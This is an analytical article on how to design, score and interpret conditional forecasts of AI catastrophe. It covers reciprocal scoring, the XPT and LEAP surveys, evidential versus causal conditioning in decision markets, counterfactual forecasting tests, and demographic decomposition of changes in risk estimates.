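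These lower figures may not be more accurate. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts, so they may know how their colleagues think. Hadshar notes some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores also make better short-range forecasts, but it is unclear whether this holds for forecasts over decades.

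Karger, Monrad and colleagues discuss several other weaknesses. Friends on different teams could coordinate their answers, and lazy forecasters could settle for an obvious guess. People might also ignore something they know if they expect the other team not to know it. The researchers suggest using large teams to address this last problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams may help when the fact is in an obscure article, but a good understanding of an unfamiliar future is harder to acquire, and someone who has it might still score better by predicting that others lack it.

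Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* is enthusiastic about the method but doubts that it protects against bias as obviously as a prediction market does. The post discusses the researchers' second study, in which two teams of superforecasters gave similar estimates of how many lives various COVID-19 policies had saved. The blogger wouldn't be much impressed even if such estimates matched published research, since a forecaster could find the best-known paper and repeat its results.

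The post also suggests a chain of markets, each open for about five years and paying out according to the price of the next. Traders would then get their money long before 2100. But the last market would still pay nobody if humanity had died out. Traders who expected this would pay less for a bet on extinction in that market, which would lower the price of the same bet in each earlier one.

When conditions are unlikely, reciprocal scoring lets organisers score all 100 questions instead of about two. It doesn't solve the problem of imagination, because two teams that overlook the same feature of a world with early AGI will still match each other's forecasts.

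Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call this kind of measure a "silver standard" in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps predict real events.

### Remote worlds that arrived

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* covers the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that were settled first. Four were about how well AI would perform on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

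| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose the organisers had asked in 2022 how dangerous AI would be if it won an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Most superforecasters would have thought that AI would almost certainly not win one by then, but it did in 2025.

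These four results don't show that forecasters generally underestimate unlikely events, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI and so are closer to one surprise than to four. Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

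These results also don't show who is right about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all the settled questions, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks. A superforecaster whose Olympiad forecast misjudged the speed of progress may still be right about how dangerous AGI would be.

Forecasters have since come to see early AGI as much more likely. In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth LEAP survey, in April and May 2026, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2047. Together, these medians suggest about a 40% chance by 2047. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so the comparison is rough,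 but the difference is large.

AI may also progress faster than the newer forecasts predicted. In that survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to be able to complete software tasks of up to 3.5 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. METR published a result of about three hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The XPT question on whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

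All of this evidence is about how well people judge the probability of a condition, and there is little evidence about how accurately they forecast an outcome under a rare condition. The institute still lists better methods for low-probability forecasts among its planned work. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using simulated worlds to train people to judge probabilities below 1%. Researchers could use the same simulations to test conditional forecasts, because they could make the rare condition happen as often as they liked and count how often the outcome followed.

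### Is "slow progress" still a live possibility?

A condition can also become impossible after forecasters have treated it as likely. In LEAP's slow-progress scenario, as worded in 2025, AI in 2030 rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from human-run laboratories.

In the same survey programme, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the one on the equations of fluid flow (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026). The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also states that AI already works with a high degree of autonomy and surpasses experts in some fields.

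Other parts of the slow scenario may still be years away. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect household robots as capable as the scenario's until mid-2032. So the scenario combines limits AI had passed by 2026 with abilities it might not have by 2030.

Taken literally, the scenario is therefore now possible only if the world loses AI systems it already has. A forecaster could imagine a war that destroys chip factories and data centres, but that world would be dangerous for other reasons. They could instead treat "slow" as the closest of the three descriptions, perhaps because robots have lagged behind, or assume that AI stays about as capable as it was in late 2026. Each reading could lead to a different risk estimate.

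The LEAP experts put the risk of catastrophe under slow progress at 2%, but they answered in May and June 2026, before the mathematical result. They were estimating the risk in a scenario where AI is only a "capable assistant," in the words of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. AI has already surpassed that level, so their estimate is a poor guide to the risk if progress slows from here, and the risk could well be higher than 2%.

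A version of the question whose condition could still come true would define slow progress relative to what AI can do when the survey opens. One commenter on the forum post suggested a similar scenario, in which AI does not improve significantly from its 2025 level.

### Milder conditions, written scenarios and joint probabilities

The simplest remedy is to ask about a more likely condition. If each condition has a 20% chance instead of 2%, a site can expect to score about 20 of 100 forecasts instead of 2, and respondents can imagine the condition more easily. For someone who doubts that AGI will arrive by 2030, the condition might be AGI by 2045, or a large advance in AI's ability to do research by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues likewise asked interviewees for events that were at least 10% likely.

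However, a forecast under a milder condition may not answer the original question. If the danger comes mainly from AGI arriving before anyone is ready, a forecast that assumes AGI in 2045 reveals little about the risk if it arrives in 2030. Questions that will be settled soon may also matter less, since the experts in the trees study expected to learn far more about extinction from events after 2030 than from earlier ones. Asking about several dates, as in Lifland's forum thread, would at least show how a person's estimate changes as the condition becomes less likely.

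Written scenarios make an unlikely condition easier to imagine. LEAP gives all respondents the same descriptions of what AI can do in software, science and housework, so they don't have to invent these details. But each added detail makes the scenario less likely, and some details can partly answer the forecasting question. In the UK government's "Take-Off" scenario, misaligned systems pose severe risks and competition takes priority over safety. A forecast that assumes all of this would be of little use for judging how dangerous rapid progress is on its own.

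Working through scenarios may also have led two superforecasters in the trees study to raise their risk estimates fourfold. But the higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, since a vivid description could make people overestimate a danger. One of the LEAP report's authors says that the panel's surveys include tests of how framing affects answers. These tests could show how much the wording matters, but not which wording gives more accurate forecasts.

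Researchers can also ask for the joint probability, such as the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and AI then causes extinction by 2100. This question has an answer even if AGI doesn't arrive by then, so nobody needs to annul it. If the outcome were less severe and the date earlier, organisers could score every forecast.

The Brier score barely rewards people for correcting a forecast of the joint probability, the chance that both the condition and the catastrophe occur. If the condition has a 2% chance, raising the conditional risk from 5% to 10% raises the joint probability from only 0.1% to 0.2%. Under the Brier score, that correction is worth 0.000001, a fiftieth of the already tiny reward for correcting the conditional forecast. A logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Under that score, both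 corrections are worth about 0.0004.

Using the joint probability also means dividing one small number by another again, and forecasters may commit the conjunction fallacy when they estimate it. Zhao, Shah and Osherson found direct conditional estimates more accurate than calculated ones, at least for simple scenes, so researchers should probably ask for the joint probability to check the conditional forecast, not to replace it. If someone gives a direct forecast of 5% but their probabilities for the joint event and the condition imply 20%, the researcher can ask what they were imagining in each case.

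## Does a conditional forecast show what a policy would do?

A conditional forecast by itself usually doesn't show what a policy would do. If the forecast treats a slowdown as evidence about the state of the world rather than as an intervention, the result can differ so much that a policy that halves the risk seems to raise it.

### A slowdown that helps but looks harmful

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening AI incident in the next few years. There is a 50% chance that governments slow AI development if it happens, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Without a slowdown, the risk of catastrophe is 20% after an incident and 4% otherwise, because an incident is a sign that AI is hard to control. A slowdown halves the risk in both cases.

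| Future | Probability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, then slowdown | 10% | 10% |
| Incident, no slowdown | 10% | 20% |
| No incident, slowdown | 4% | 2% |
| No incident, no slowdown | 76% | 4% |

A forecaster who believes all this should give the following answers:

P(U|slowdown) = (0.10 × 10% + 0.04 × 2%) / 0.14 ≈ 7.7%

P(U|no slowdown) = (0.10 × 20% + 0.76 × 4%) / 0.86 ≈ 5.9%

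The slowdown looks harmful because most slowdowns follow an incident. Learning that a slowdown has happened raises the probability that an incident has happened from 20% to 71%, and this raises the forecast risk by more than the slowdown lowers it. In this example, the forecast with a slowdown would be lower than the forecast without one only if the slowdown cut the risk by more than 62%.

If someone imposed a slowdown regardless of events, the chance of an incident would stay at 20%. The risk would then be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If someone ruled a slowdown out, it would be 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4%, or 7.2%. Statisticians write P(U|do(c)) for the probability of U if someone brings c about. With i standing for whether the incident happens, the two quantities are

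P(U|c) = Σ P(U|c, i) × P(i|c)

P(U|do(c)) = Σ P(U|c, i) × P(i)

They average the same risks, but the conditional forecast gives more weight to the incidents that tend to accompany slowdowns.

The 7.7% is an evidential answer and the 3.6% is a causal one, and philosophers have long disagreed about which kind should guide choices. Price (2011) describes the dispute as a clash between a principle of choice sensitive to causes and one sensitive only to evidence. In this example, both principles recommend the same choice to a government that knows whether an incident has happened. It would compare 10% with 20%, or 2% with 4%, and both comparisons favour a slowdown. Someone answering a survey years earlier doesn't know whether an incident will happen.

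### The superforecasters and "no aligned AGI"

An evidential answer can look odd, as one result from the conditional trees study shows. The condition was that by 2070 no AI system would have both AGI-like abilities, such as answering hard questions in many subjects, and good evidence of alignment. That evidence had to include results on leading alignment tests and the opinion of surveyed experts.

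Assuming no aligned AGI, the eight superforecasters multiplied their estimates of extinction risk by 0.8 on average. It was the only condition that lowered their average estimate, even though it sounds like bad news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all.

A hypothetical example shows how this could work. A forecaster puts the overall risk at 0.25%, the superforecasters' average, and gives the condition a 34% chance, as they did. She divides the 34% into a 24% chance of no AGI, which she considers perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that only unaligned AGI exists, in which case she puts the risk at 0.68%. Her risk estimate given "no aligned AGI" is then 0.10 × 0.68% / 0.34, or 0.2%, which is 0.8 times her overall estimate. If aligned AGI does exist, her estimate must be about 0.28%. She thinks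 unaligned AGI is more than twice as dangerous as aligned AGI, yet learning that there is no aligned AGI would lower her estimate of the risk.

If the 0.8 were a causal effect, it would imply that alignment researchers should stop work. The six experts who answered the question instead raised their estimates, by a factor of 1.5 on average. They may have been more confident that some kind of AGI would exist by 2070, in which case "no aligned AGI" would mostly mean that AGI existed but nobody had managed to align it. The question also had the highest value-of-information score of any the experts rated, at 14.7% of the maximum.

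That score would be the same whichever event caused the other. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a version of the measure that compares the joint probability of two events with what it would be if they were independent, and notes that this requires no causal information. The links in the trees study didn't have to be causal either. That is fine for finding warning signs, since a good warning sign needn't cause the danger, but it makes a list of high-scoring events a poor guide to what governments should bring about or prevent.

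### Why an early date can look dangerous

Dates raise the same problem. AGI might arrive early because governments imposed few rules, and weak rules might be dangerous whenever AGI came.

Suppose weak and strong rules are equally likely, and the risk of AI catastrophe is 12% with weak rules and 4% with strong ones, whenever AGI arrives. AGI arrives by 2035 in 60% of futures with weak rules and 20% of those with strong rules. Three-quarters of the futures with AGI by 2035 then have weak rules, compared with a third of the rest. A forecaster should put the risk at 10% if AGI arrives by 2035 and about 6.7% if it doesn't, even though the arrival date itself doesn't affect the risk.

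An easier technical path could have the opposite effect. If AGI arrives early because current methods need only a modest extension, researchers may already understand those methods fairly well. A forecaster might therefore give early AGI a lower risk than they would expect if a government sped up research on an unfamiliar design.

LEAP's fivefold difference in forecast risk between rapid and slow progress therefore doesn't show that slowing progress would cut the risk by four-fifths. Some of the difference may come from other ways in which worlds with rapid progress differ from worlds with slow progress. Respondents may instead have imagined the same world with only the speed of progress changed, in which case more of the difference would be causal.

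### The argument over decision markets

People who study betting markets have argued about this problem for decades. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to advise on decisions, and he later called a system of government that would rely on them "futarchy".

Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of moving troops. One contract pays $1 if the troops move, and another pays $1 if they move and war follows. If the contracts cost 30 cents and 6 cents, the implied probability of war given the move is 6/30, or 20%. A government would compare this with the probability of war if the troops stay. The slides list "decision selection bias" as a potential problem.

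Hanson's later post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates the bias with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only the range of possible share prices with and without the executive, but the board will know the actual values when it decides. The price given dismissal therefore reflects only cases where the board would choose dismissal, and the price given retention reflects only cases where it would keep the executive. In Hanson's example, the traders' information favours dismissal, but the conditional prices favour keeping the executive. He designed this as a worst case and says that such reversals are rare when he varies the relationship between the two values.

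In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets have the same problems as observational studies. In June 2025, Dynomight compared these markets to the evidence on vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels of the vitamin are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little.

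Another of Dynomight's examples is closer to AI policy. Traders betting on whether there would be a nuclear war if the US imposed a no-fly zone over Ukraine would consider the danger of direct combat with Russia. They would also consider what they could infer about the president from the decision, since a president who made it might be inclined to take other risks too.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made the basic point in 2015, using an imaginary US election as an example. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* credits Caspar Oesterheld with a similar observation in 2017, that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken.

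Dynomight argues that letting market prices settle the decision doesn't solve the problem either, even though officials' moods and secrets would no longer matter. The argument uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The coin with the higher market price gets flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and buyers of the other coin's contracts get their money back.

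Coin A is the better choice on current information. But if traders expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, a contract on B is worth almost $1. It pays a full dollar if B always lands heads, and traders get a refund if B always lands tails, because A's price will then be higher. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed B's type 24 hours before the close, people had already bid B far above A.

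Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts fixes the problem as long as bets are refunded when their price loses. Two traders can agree about every case in which the bet stands but disagree about what a policy would do in the cases where the market cancels the bet. They will pay the same price, although their overall estimates of the policy's effect differ.

One reader objected that these distortions mostly affect options the market is unlikely to choose. Someone who overpays for an unlikely option expects a refund, but would stop overpaying if their own bids might cause it to be chosen. On this view, the market might still pick the right option even though its prices for unlikely ones are unreliable. But such prices would then be a poor way to judge an international slowdown, which even Plan A calls unlikely.

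In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the coin prices are badly biased, but argues that this bias arises only when traders set prices, new information then appears, and someone uses it to decide. To avoid this, he proposes announcing decisions just before making them and letting people with inside information trade. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as an option.

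With coin B, the expectation of learning more makes an uncertain option look better than it is. A slowdown could look better than it is in the same way if governments adopt it only after research shows that it would work. In the incident example, the bias made the slowdown look worse. A reader who doesn't know what governments will learn before they act can't tell whether to adjust a conditional forecast up or down.

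### Honest forecasts and random decisions

Traders may also have a reason to misstate their beliefs. In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that when a decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast, a trader can gain by exaggerating the prospects of a worse option.

Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the higher market forecast of preventing a disaster, and will pay traders for improving that policy's forecast. The forecast is 80% for policy A, which a trader thinks is right, and 10% for policy B, which she thinks should be 75%. If she corrects B's forecast to 75%, the government adopts A and she earns nothing. If she pushes it to 81%, the government adopts B and pays her well, because 81% is much more accurate than 10%.

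Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that a market can reward honesty on each trade if the decision-maker always leaves some chance of choosing every option. The market multiplies the payment for an option by one over its chance of being chosen. If an option has probability q and its forecast earns a score of s, the expected payment is

q × (s/q) = s

This is the same as if the decision-maker were certain to choose it. But if the chance of choosing it is 1%, the payment is a hundred times as large, so whoever runs the market could lose a lot of money.

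Randomising also solves the evidential problem, because an AI incident can't influence a coin toss. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, only if both show one, tossing a coin to decide the policy. Prices conditional on a double one would reflect the policy's effect, and the government would decide by chance only once in 36 times.

Cancelling a good change at random does less harm than making a bad one, so Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would have accepted. A commenter asked whether the forecasts would then have to be conditional on random rejection, and it seems they would. If the market favours half of all proposals, random rejections make up only about 5% of all rejections, so a forecast conditional only on rejection would still mostly describe proposals that looked bad.

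Random assignment isn't realistic for a treaty between the United States and China, because neither country would let chance decide whether to sign or abandon one. A regulator could randomise something smaller, such as which AI companies it inspects first, and compare security failures at companies inspected earlier and later. It couldn't measure the inspections' effect on human extinction this way, because that outcome would be the same for both groups.

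### FOCUS and simulated worlds

Researchers can test how well people judge causal effects by using simulations they can rerun. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, did this in its FOCUS programme (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Participants read about one run of a simulation and estimated what would have happened if something in it had been different.

Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. Over a year, 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions about four simulations, including a pandemic and the strategy game Civilization V. They competed against intelligence students and against teams from two research companies, one of which recruited members of the public. One question was whether the Inca would still have been the strongest civilisation on turn 500 if the river around their capital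 had dried up at the start. The researchers could answer it by rerunning the game many times without the river.

The superforecasters had a 57-page report on the game and data from 50 other games. Karger, who was on the team, first counted how often each outcome occurred in those games, then considered the river. Quartz attributes the team's success to combining general frequencies with details of the case.

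In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, recorded while FOCUS was running, Tetlock said that some people who knew Civilization V very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about the game but used simple statistical rules did reasonably well. The teams weren't allowed to test the changes themselves and could study only correlations, so they were in much the same position as analysts of real events.

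IARPA says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures. The programme shows that researchers can score causal forecasts and suggests that expertise in a subject isn't enough to make good ones, but it provides little basis for estimating how large people's errors would be on AI policy. FOCUS forecasters also answered questions about a history they had read, and they could draw on 50 similar games. People forecasting the effects of AI policy have no comparable record of past cases in which AGI was developed.

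Karger has since helped build a similar test for AI systems, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. The researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing and let it continue, so they could score forecasts of the change's effect. In small pilots, they gave a civilisation 500 gold or switched its government to a republic. All nine AI models had small positive average gains, from 0.013 to 0.062, on the researchers' measure of response to the change.

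As a check, Lee and colleagues gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, questions with conditional wording but no real change. Its error score fell only from 0.169 to 0.165, which suggests that the wording alone didn't explain how models responded. They also plan to score evidential forecasts by collecting many games and seeing which events occur together. Giving the same forecasters both kinds of question would show directly whether they confuse the two, but the first release doesn't include evidential questions. The ten people in its human pilot answered only ordinary forecasting questions.

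### Can better wording fix the problem?

Asking forecasters just before a decision removes much of the problem. In the slowdown example, they would know by then whether the incident had happened, and their answers would show that the slowdown halves the risk. Officials might still have secret information, so Hanson wants insiders to take part.

However, surveys about AI catastrophe usually ask about policies years in advance, and specifying a date doesn't help much. "If a slowdown begins on 1 March 2028" still leaves time for an earlier incident that could prompt the slowdown. A fixed date does rule out reverse causation, in which signs of catastrophe after that date lead to the policy.

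The question could instead state why governments adopted the policy. For example, it could say that the United States and China agreed to a slowdown as part of a trade deal unrelated to AI's dangers. In the example, the forecaster should then put the risk at 3.6%, the correct causal answer.

The comparison question needs the same care. If it assumes only "no slowdown", the answer is 5.9%, and the policy seems to cut the risk by about two-fifths instead of half. A matching question would assume that the trade talks failed for unrelated reasons. Even then, countries that can agree on a large trade deal probably get along better than countries that can't. A closer match would be between a world where a law passes by one vote and a world where it fails by one vote, since the two would otherwise be almost identical.

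In the simple example, researchers could also find the policy's effect by asking respondents to assume whether the incident happens as well as whether the policy is in place. Respondents would give the risk for each of the four futures in the table, and researchers would weight the answers by the overall chance of an incident. The Manifold market that compared adequate and insufficient responses to an AI catastrophe partly took this approach.

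It works less well if incidents vary in severity. Suppose half of all incidents are mild, with a 10% risk of catastrophe afterwards, and half are severe, with a 30% risk. Governments slow down after 20% of mild incidents and 80% of severe ones, and a slowdown still halves the risk. Given an incident, the forecast is then 13% with a slowdown and 14% without one. The policy looks almost useless because the forecasts group mild and severe incidents together. Separating them would help, but each additional yes-or-no detail doubles the number of futures to forecast, which is how the trees study reached 16.

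The order of events matters too. If a slowdown comes first and prevents some incidents, a forecast that assumes an incident leaves out this benefit. Suppose the slowdown lowers the chance of an incident from 20% to 10% and does nothing else. The overall risk of catastrophe falls from 7.2% to 5.6%, but the risk given an incident stays at 20%. The question should therefore specify an incident that happens before governments decide whether to slow down.

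The simplest remedy is to ask for the causal effect directly, with a question such as "If governments imposed this slowdown whatever else had happened, how would the risk change?" Respondents can then allow for incidents, politics and any other relevant factors without the researchers having to list them. The Delphi experts may have answered something close to this question, because they rated the same risks with and without mitigations. Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A is harder to interpret as the effect of the plan, because governments that carried it out would probably be unusually cooperative and competent.

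A direct causal question is also harder to score than an ordinary conditional one. If the slowdown happens, researchers can see what follows, but they can never see what would have followed without it. Tetlock says people tend to imagine alternative histories that suit their politics. For example, conservatives are sure the Cold War would have continued without Ronald Reagan, while liberals think the Soviet Union would have collapsed anyway. People who already favour or oppose a slowdown could be just as sure of its effects.

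Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by asking the same respondents for both forecasts. In the example, if someone answers 7.7% for news of a slowdown and 3.6% for an imposed one, the higher figure reflects what the news would reveal about the world. If the respondent gives the same number twice, a follow-up question could establish whether they think a slowdown would reveal nothing or overlooked the difference between the questions.

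## Can these forecasts show whether alignment has come to look harder?

The published forecasts can't yet show whether alignment has come to look harder, because nobody appears to have published a series in which the same people answered the same conditional question about AI catastrophe more than once. With two such rounds, researchers could use a method from demography to work out how much of a change in someone's overall estimate comes from new expectations about timelines and how much from new estimates of the danger.

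The nearest substitute is a series of surveys of AI researchers. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI fell from 14% to 9%. In both years, 57% rated alignment as harder than other problems in AI. The surveys therefore give no clear sign that researchers came to see alignment as harder over that year, but each survey drew a new sample, and later results have not been published.

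### Separating dates from danger

A country's death rate can rise because people of each age have become more likely to die, or because the population has grown older. In 1955, Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate these two effects. Paglino calls it the classic method in *Estimating group-specific contributions to differences between demographic measures*. In Riffe's (2024) terms, it divides the difference between two weighted averages into an effect of structure (here, the mix of ages) and an effect of the values (the death rate at each age).

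A forecast of catastrophe is also a weighted average, by the law of total probability. Conditions take the place of age groups, and conditional risks take the place of death rates. Write w for the probability of a condition and r for the risk if it holds, with 0 for the earlier survey and 1 for the later one. Then

change in P(U) = Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2 + Σ (r₁ − r₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2

The first sum is the timing part if the conditions are dates, and the second sum is the risk part. The conditions must cover every possibility without overlapping.

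Take a forecaster whose probability of AGI by 2035 rises from 40% to 70%. Over the same year, her estimate of the risk falls from 10% to 8% if AGI arrives by then, and from 3% to 2% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate goes from 5.8% to 6.2%. The two parts are

timing: 0.3 × 9 − 0.3 × 2.5 = +1.95 points

risk: −2 × 0.55 − 1 × 0.45 = −1.55 points

They add up to the 0.4-point rise. She now thinks AGI is less dangerous whether it comes early or late, and her total rose only because she expects it sooner. Someone who saw only her totals would think she had come to see AGI as slightly more dangerous.

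The formula uses averages of the old and new figures because the split between timing and risk would otherwise depend on which was changed first. Changing the dates first would attribute +2.1 points to timing and −1.7 to risk, while changing the risks first would attribute +1.8 to timing and −1.4 to risk.

Researchers should do this for each respondent and then average each part across the group. Those averages add up to the change in the group's mean forecast. A calculation from group medians could mix one person's dates with another's risks.

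A factor's part in a change can be zero even when the factor matters a great deal. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* uses poverty as an example. Race may help explain who is poor in a given year, but it may explain little of the change in the poverty rate between two years if the population's racial composition has hardly changed. Similarly, a forecaster may think that early AGI is ten times as dangerous as late AGI, but the timing part will be zero unless her probabilities for the dates change.

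### Adding policy

The −1.55 points could still come entirely from politics. The table shows two invented forecasters who started with identical views and both raised the chance of early AGI from 40% to 70%. Both now put the risk at 8% if AGI comes early and 2% if it comes late, but for different reasons.

| | Both, last year | Forecaster A, this year | Forecaster B, this year |
|---|---|---|---|
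| Chance of strong safeguards if AGI is early | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of strong safeguards if AGI is late | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Risk: early AGI, strong safeguards | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Risk: early AGI, weak safeguards | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Risk: late AGI, strong safeguards | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Risk: late AGI, weak safeguards | 5% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Overall risk | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Forecaster A now expects governments to do more and hasn't changed her mind about the danger in any of the four futures. Forecaster B now thinks AGI is more dangerous in all four, but he expects so many more safeguards that his risk estimate for each date still falls.

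To separate policy from danger, an analyst can apply Kitagawa's method again within each date. For forecaster B, if AGI is early, the better chance of safeguards lowers the risk by 4 points and the greater danger raises it by 2. If AGI is late, the figures are −1.8 and +0.8. Weighting these by the average chances of early and late AGI, 55% and 45%, gives

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
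| Timing | +1.95 | +1.95 |
| Policy | −1.55 | −3.01 |
| Risk within each future | 0 | +1.46 |
| Total change, in points | +0.40 | +0.40 |

A survey that fixed only dates would give identical results for these two people, though only one of them has come to see AGI as more dangerous.

The result depends partly on the order in which the factors are taken, which here starts with dates. Both forecasters think safeguards are less likely if AGI is early, so the timing part includes some of the danger of weak rules. Taking policy first would give somewhat different parts, so analysts should choose the order before seeing the answers. The Census Bureau's manual covers any number of factors, so researchers could add others, such as the number of competing companies.

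### What the rest of the change contains

Forecaster B's +1.46 points could come from misuse rather than alignment. Suppose that last year he split the 4% risk with early AGI and strong safeguards into 3 points from misaligned AI and 1 point from people using obedient AI to build weapons. If he now puts misuse at 3 points, the risk rises to 6% even though his view of alignment hasn't changed.

He might also have learned that AI companies are spending less on safety research than he expected, or that one of them hid a failed test. Either would make him expect worse results even if he thought the technical problem was no harder than before. "Strong safeguards" also leaves much of policy unspecified, so he may have come to expect the same laws with fewer inspectors.

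These other influences can be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, three participants lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice. In a survey that fixed only the date of AGI, a change like theirs would have lowered the conditional risk estimates, and a reader could have mistaken that for evidence that alignment had come to look easier.

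### Conditions, definitions and panels that drift

A condition such as "AGI by 2030" fixes the date but not the time left to prepare. That time was eight years for someone answering in 2022 and is only four for someone answering in 2026. If a forecaster had counted on eight years of steady safety work and thinks people wasted the first four, she should raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe, even if she considers alignment just as hard as before.

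The passing of time can also lower the estimate. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster thought that if AGI came by 2030, it was equally likely to arrive in the first or second half of that period. She put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it arrived in the first half and 10% if it arrived in the second, so her estimate given AGI by 2030 was 15%. If the first half passes without AGI, only the safer half is left, and her estimate falls to 10% even though she has learned nothing about alignment.

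Policy conditions also change in meaning between surveys. "Business as usual" includes whatever rules are already in force, so each new law changes what respondents to the next survey assume.

The definition of AGI can make an even larger difference. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The two definitions sound almost equivalent, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If one survey used "tasks" and the next used "occupations", the timing part would be very large even if nobody had changed their mind.

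LEAP's definition of AGI compares AI with how well professionals performed in 2025. Fixing the year guards against one kind of drift, since the definition would otherwise become harder to meet as professionals used better AI tools.

The average forecast can also shift because the panel changes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so recruiting more of them would lower the average. In an extreme example, the audience at a Harvard University event on the risk of extinction from AI answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend,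 but also to the years between the surveys and to added wording that AI development would be "unimpeded".

Surveying the same people again avoids this problem only if enough of them reply. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey, but could match new forecasts to old ones for only 49. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and in 2016 that group had expected human-level AI decades sooner than North Americans did. Comparing all 352 original answers with the 49 new ones could therefore show later dates even if no one had changed their mind. Zhang and colleagues compared the 49 people's new answers with their own earlier ones, which removes that error but leaves a small and less representative group.

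### Which forecasts have been repeated?

LEAP comes closest to the right design because it surveys the same panel repeatedly. The panel's average forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose only slightly between the first and eighth surveys. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level on the ten-level scale and 11% lowered it by that much. A small average change can hide large individual changes in opposite directions. However, the question didn't hold timelines or policy fixed, and a large impact isn't necessarily harmful.

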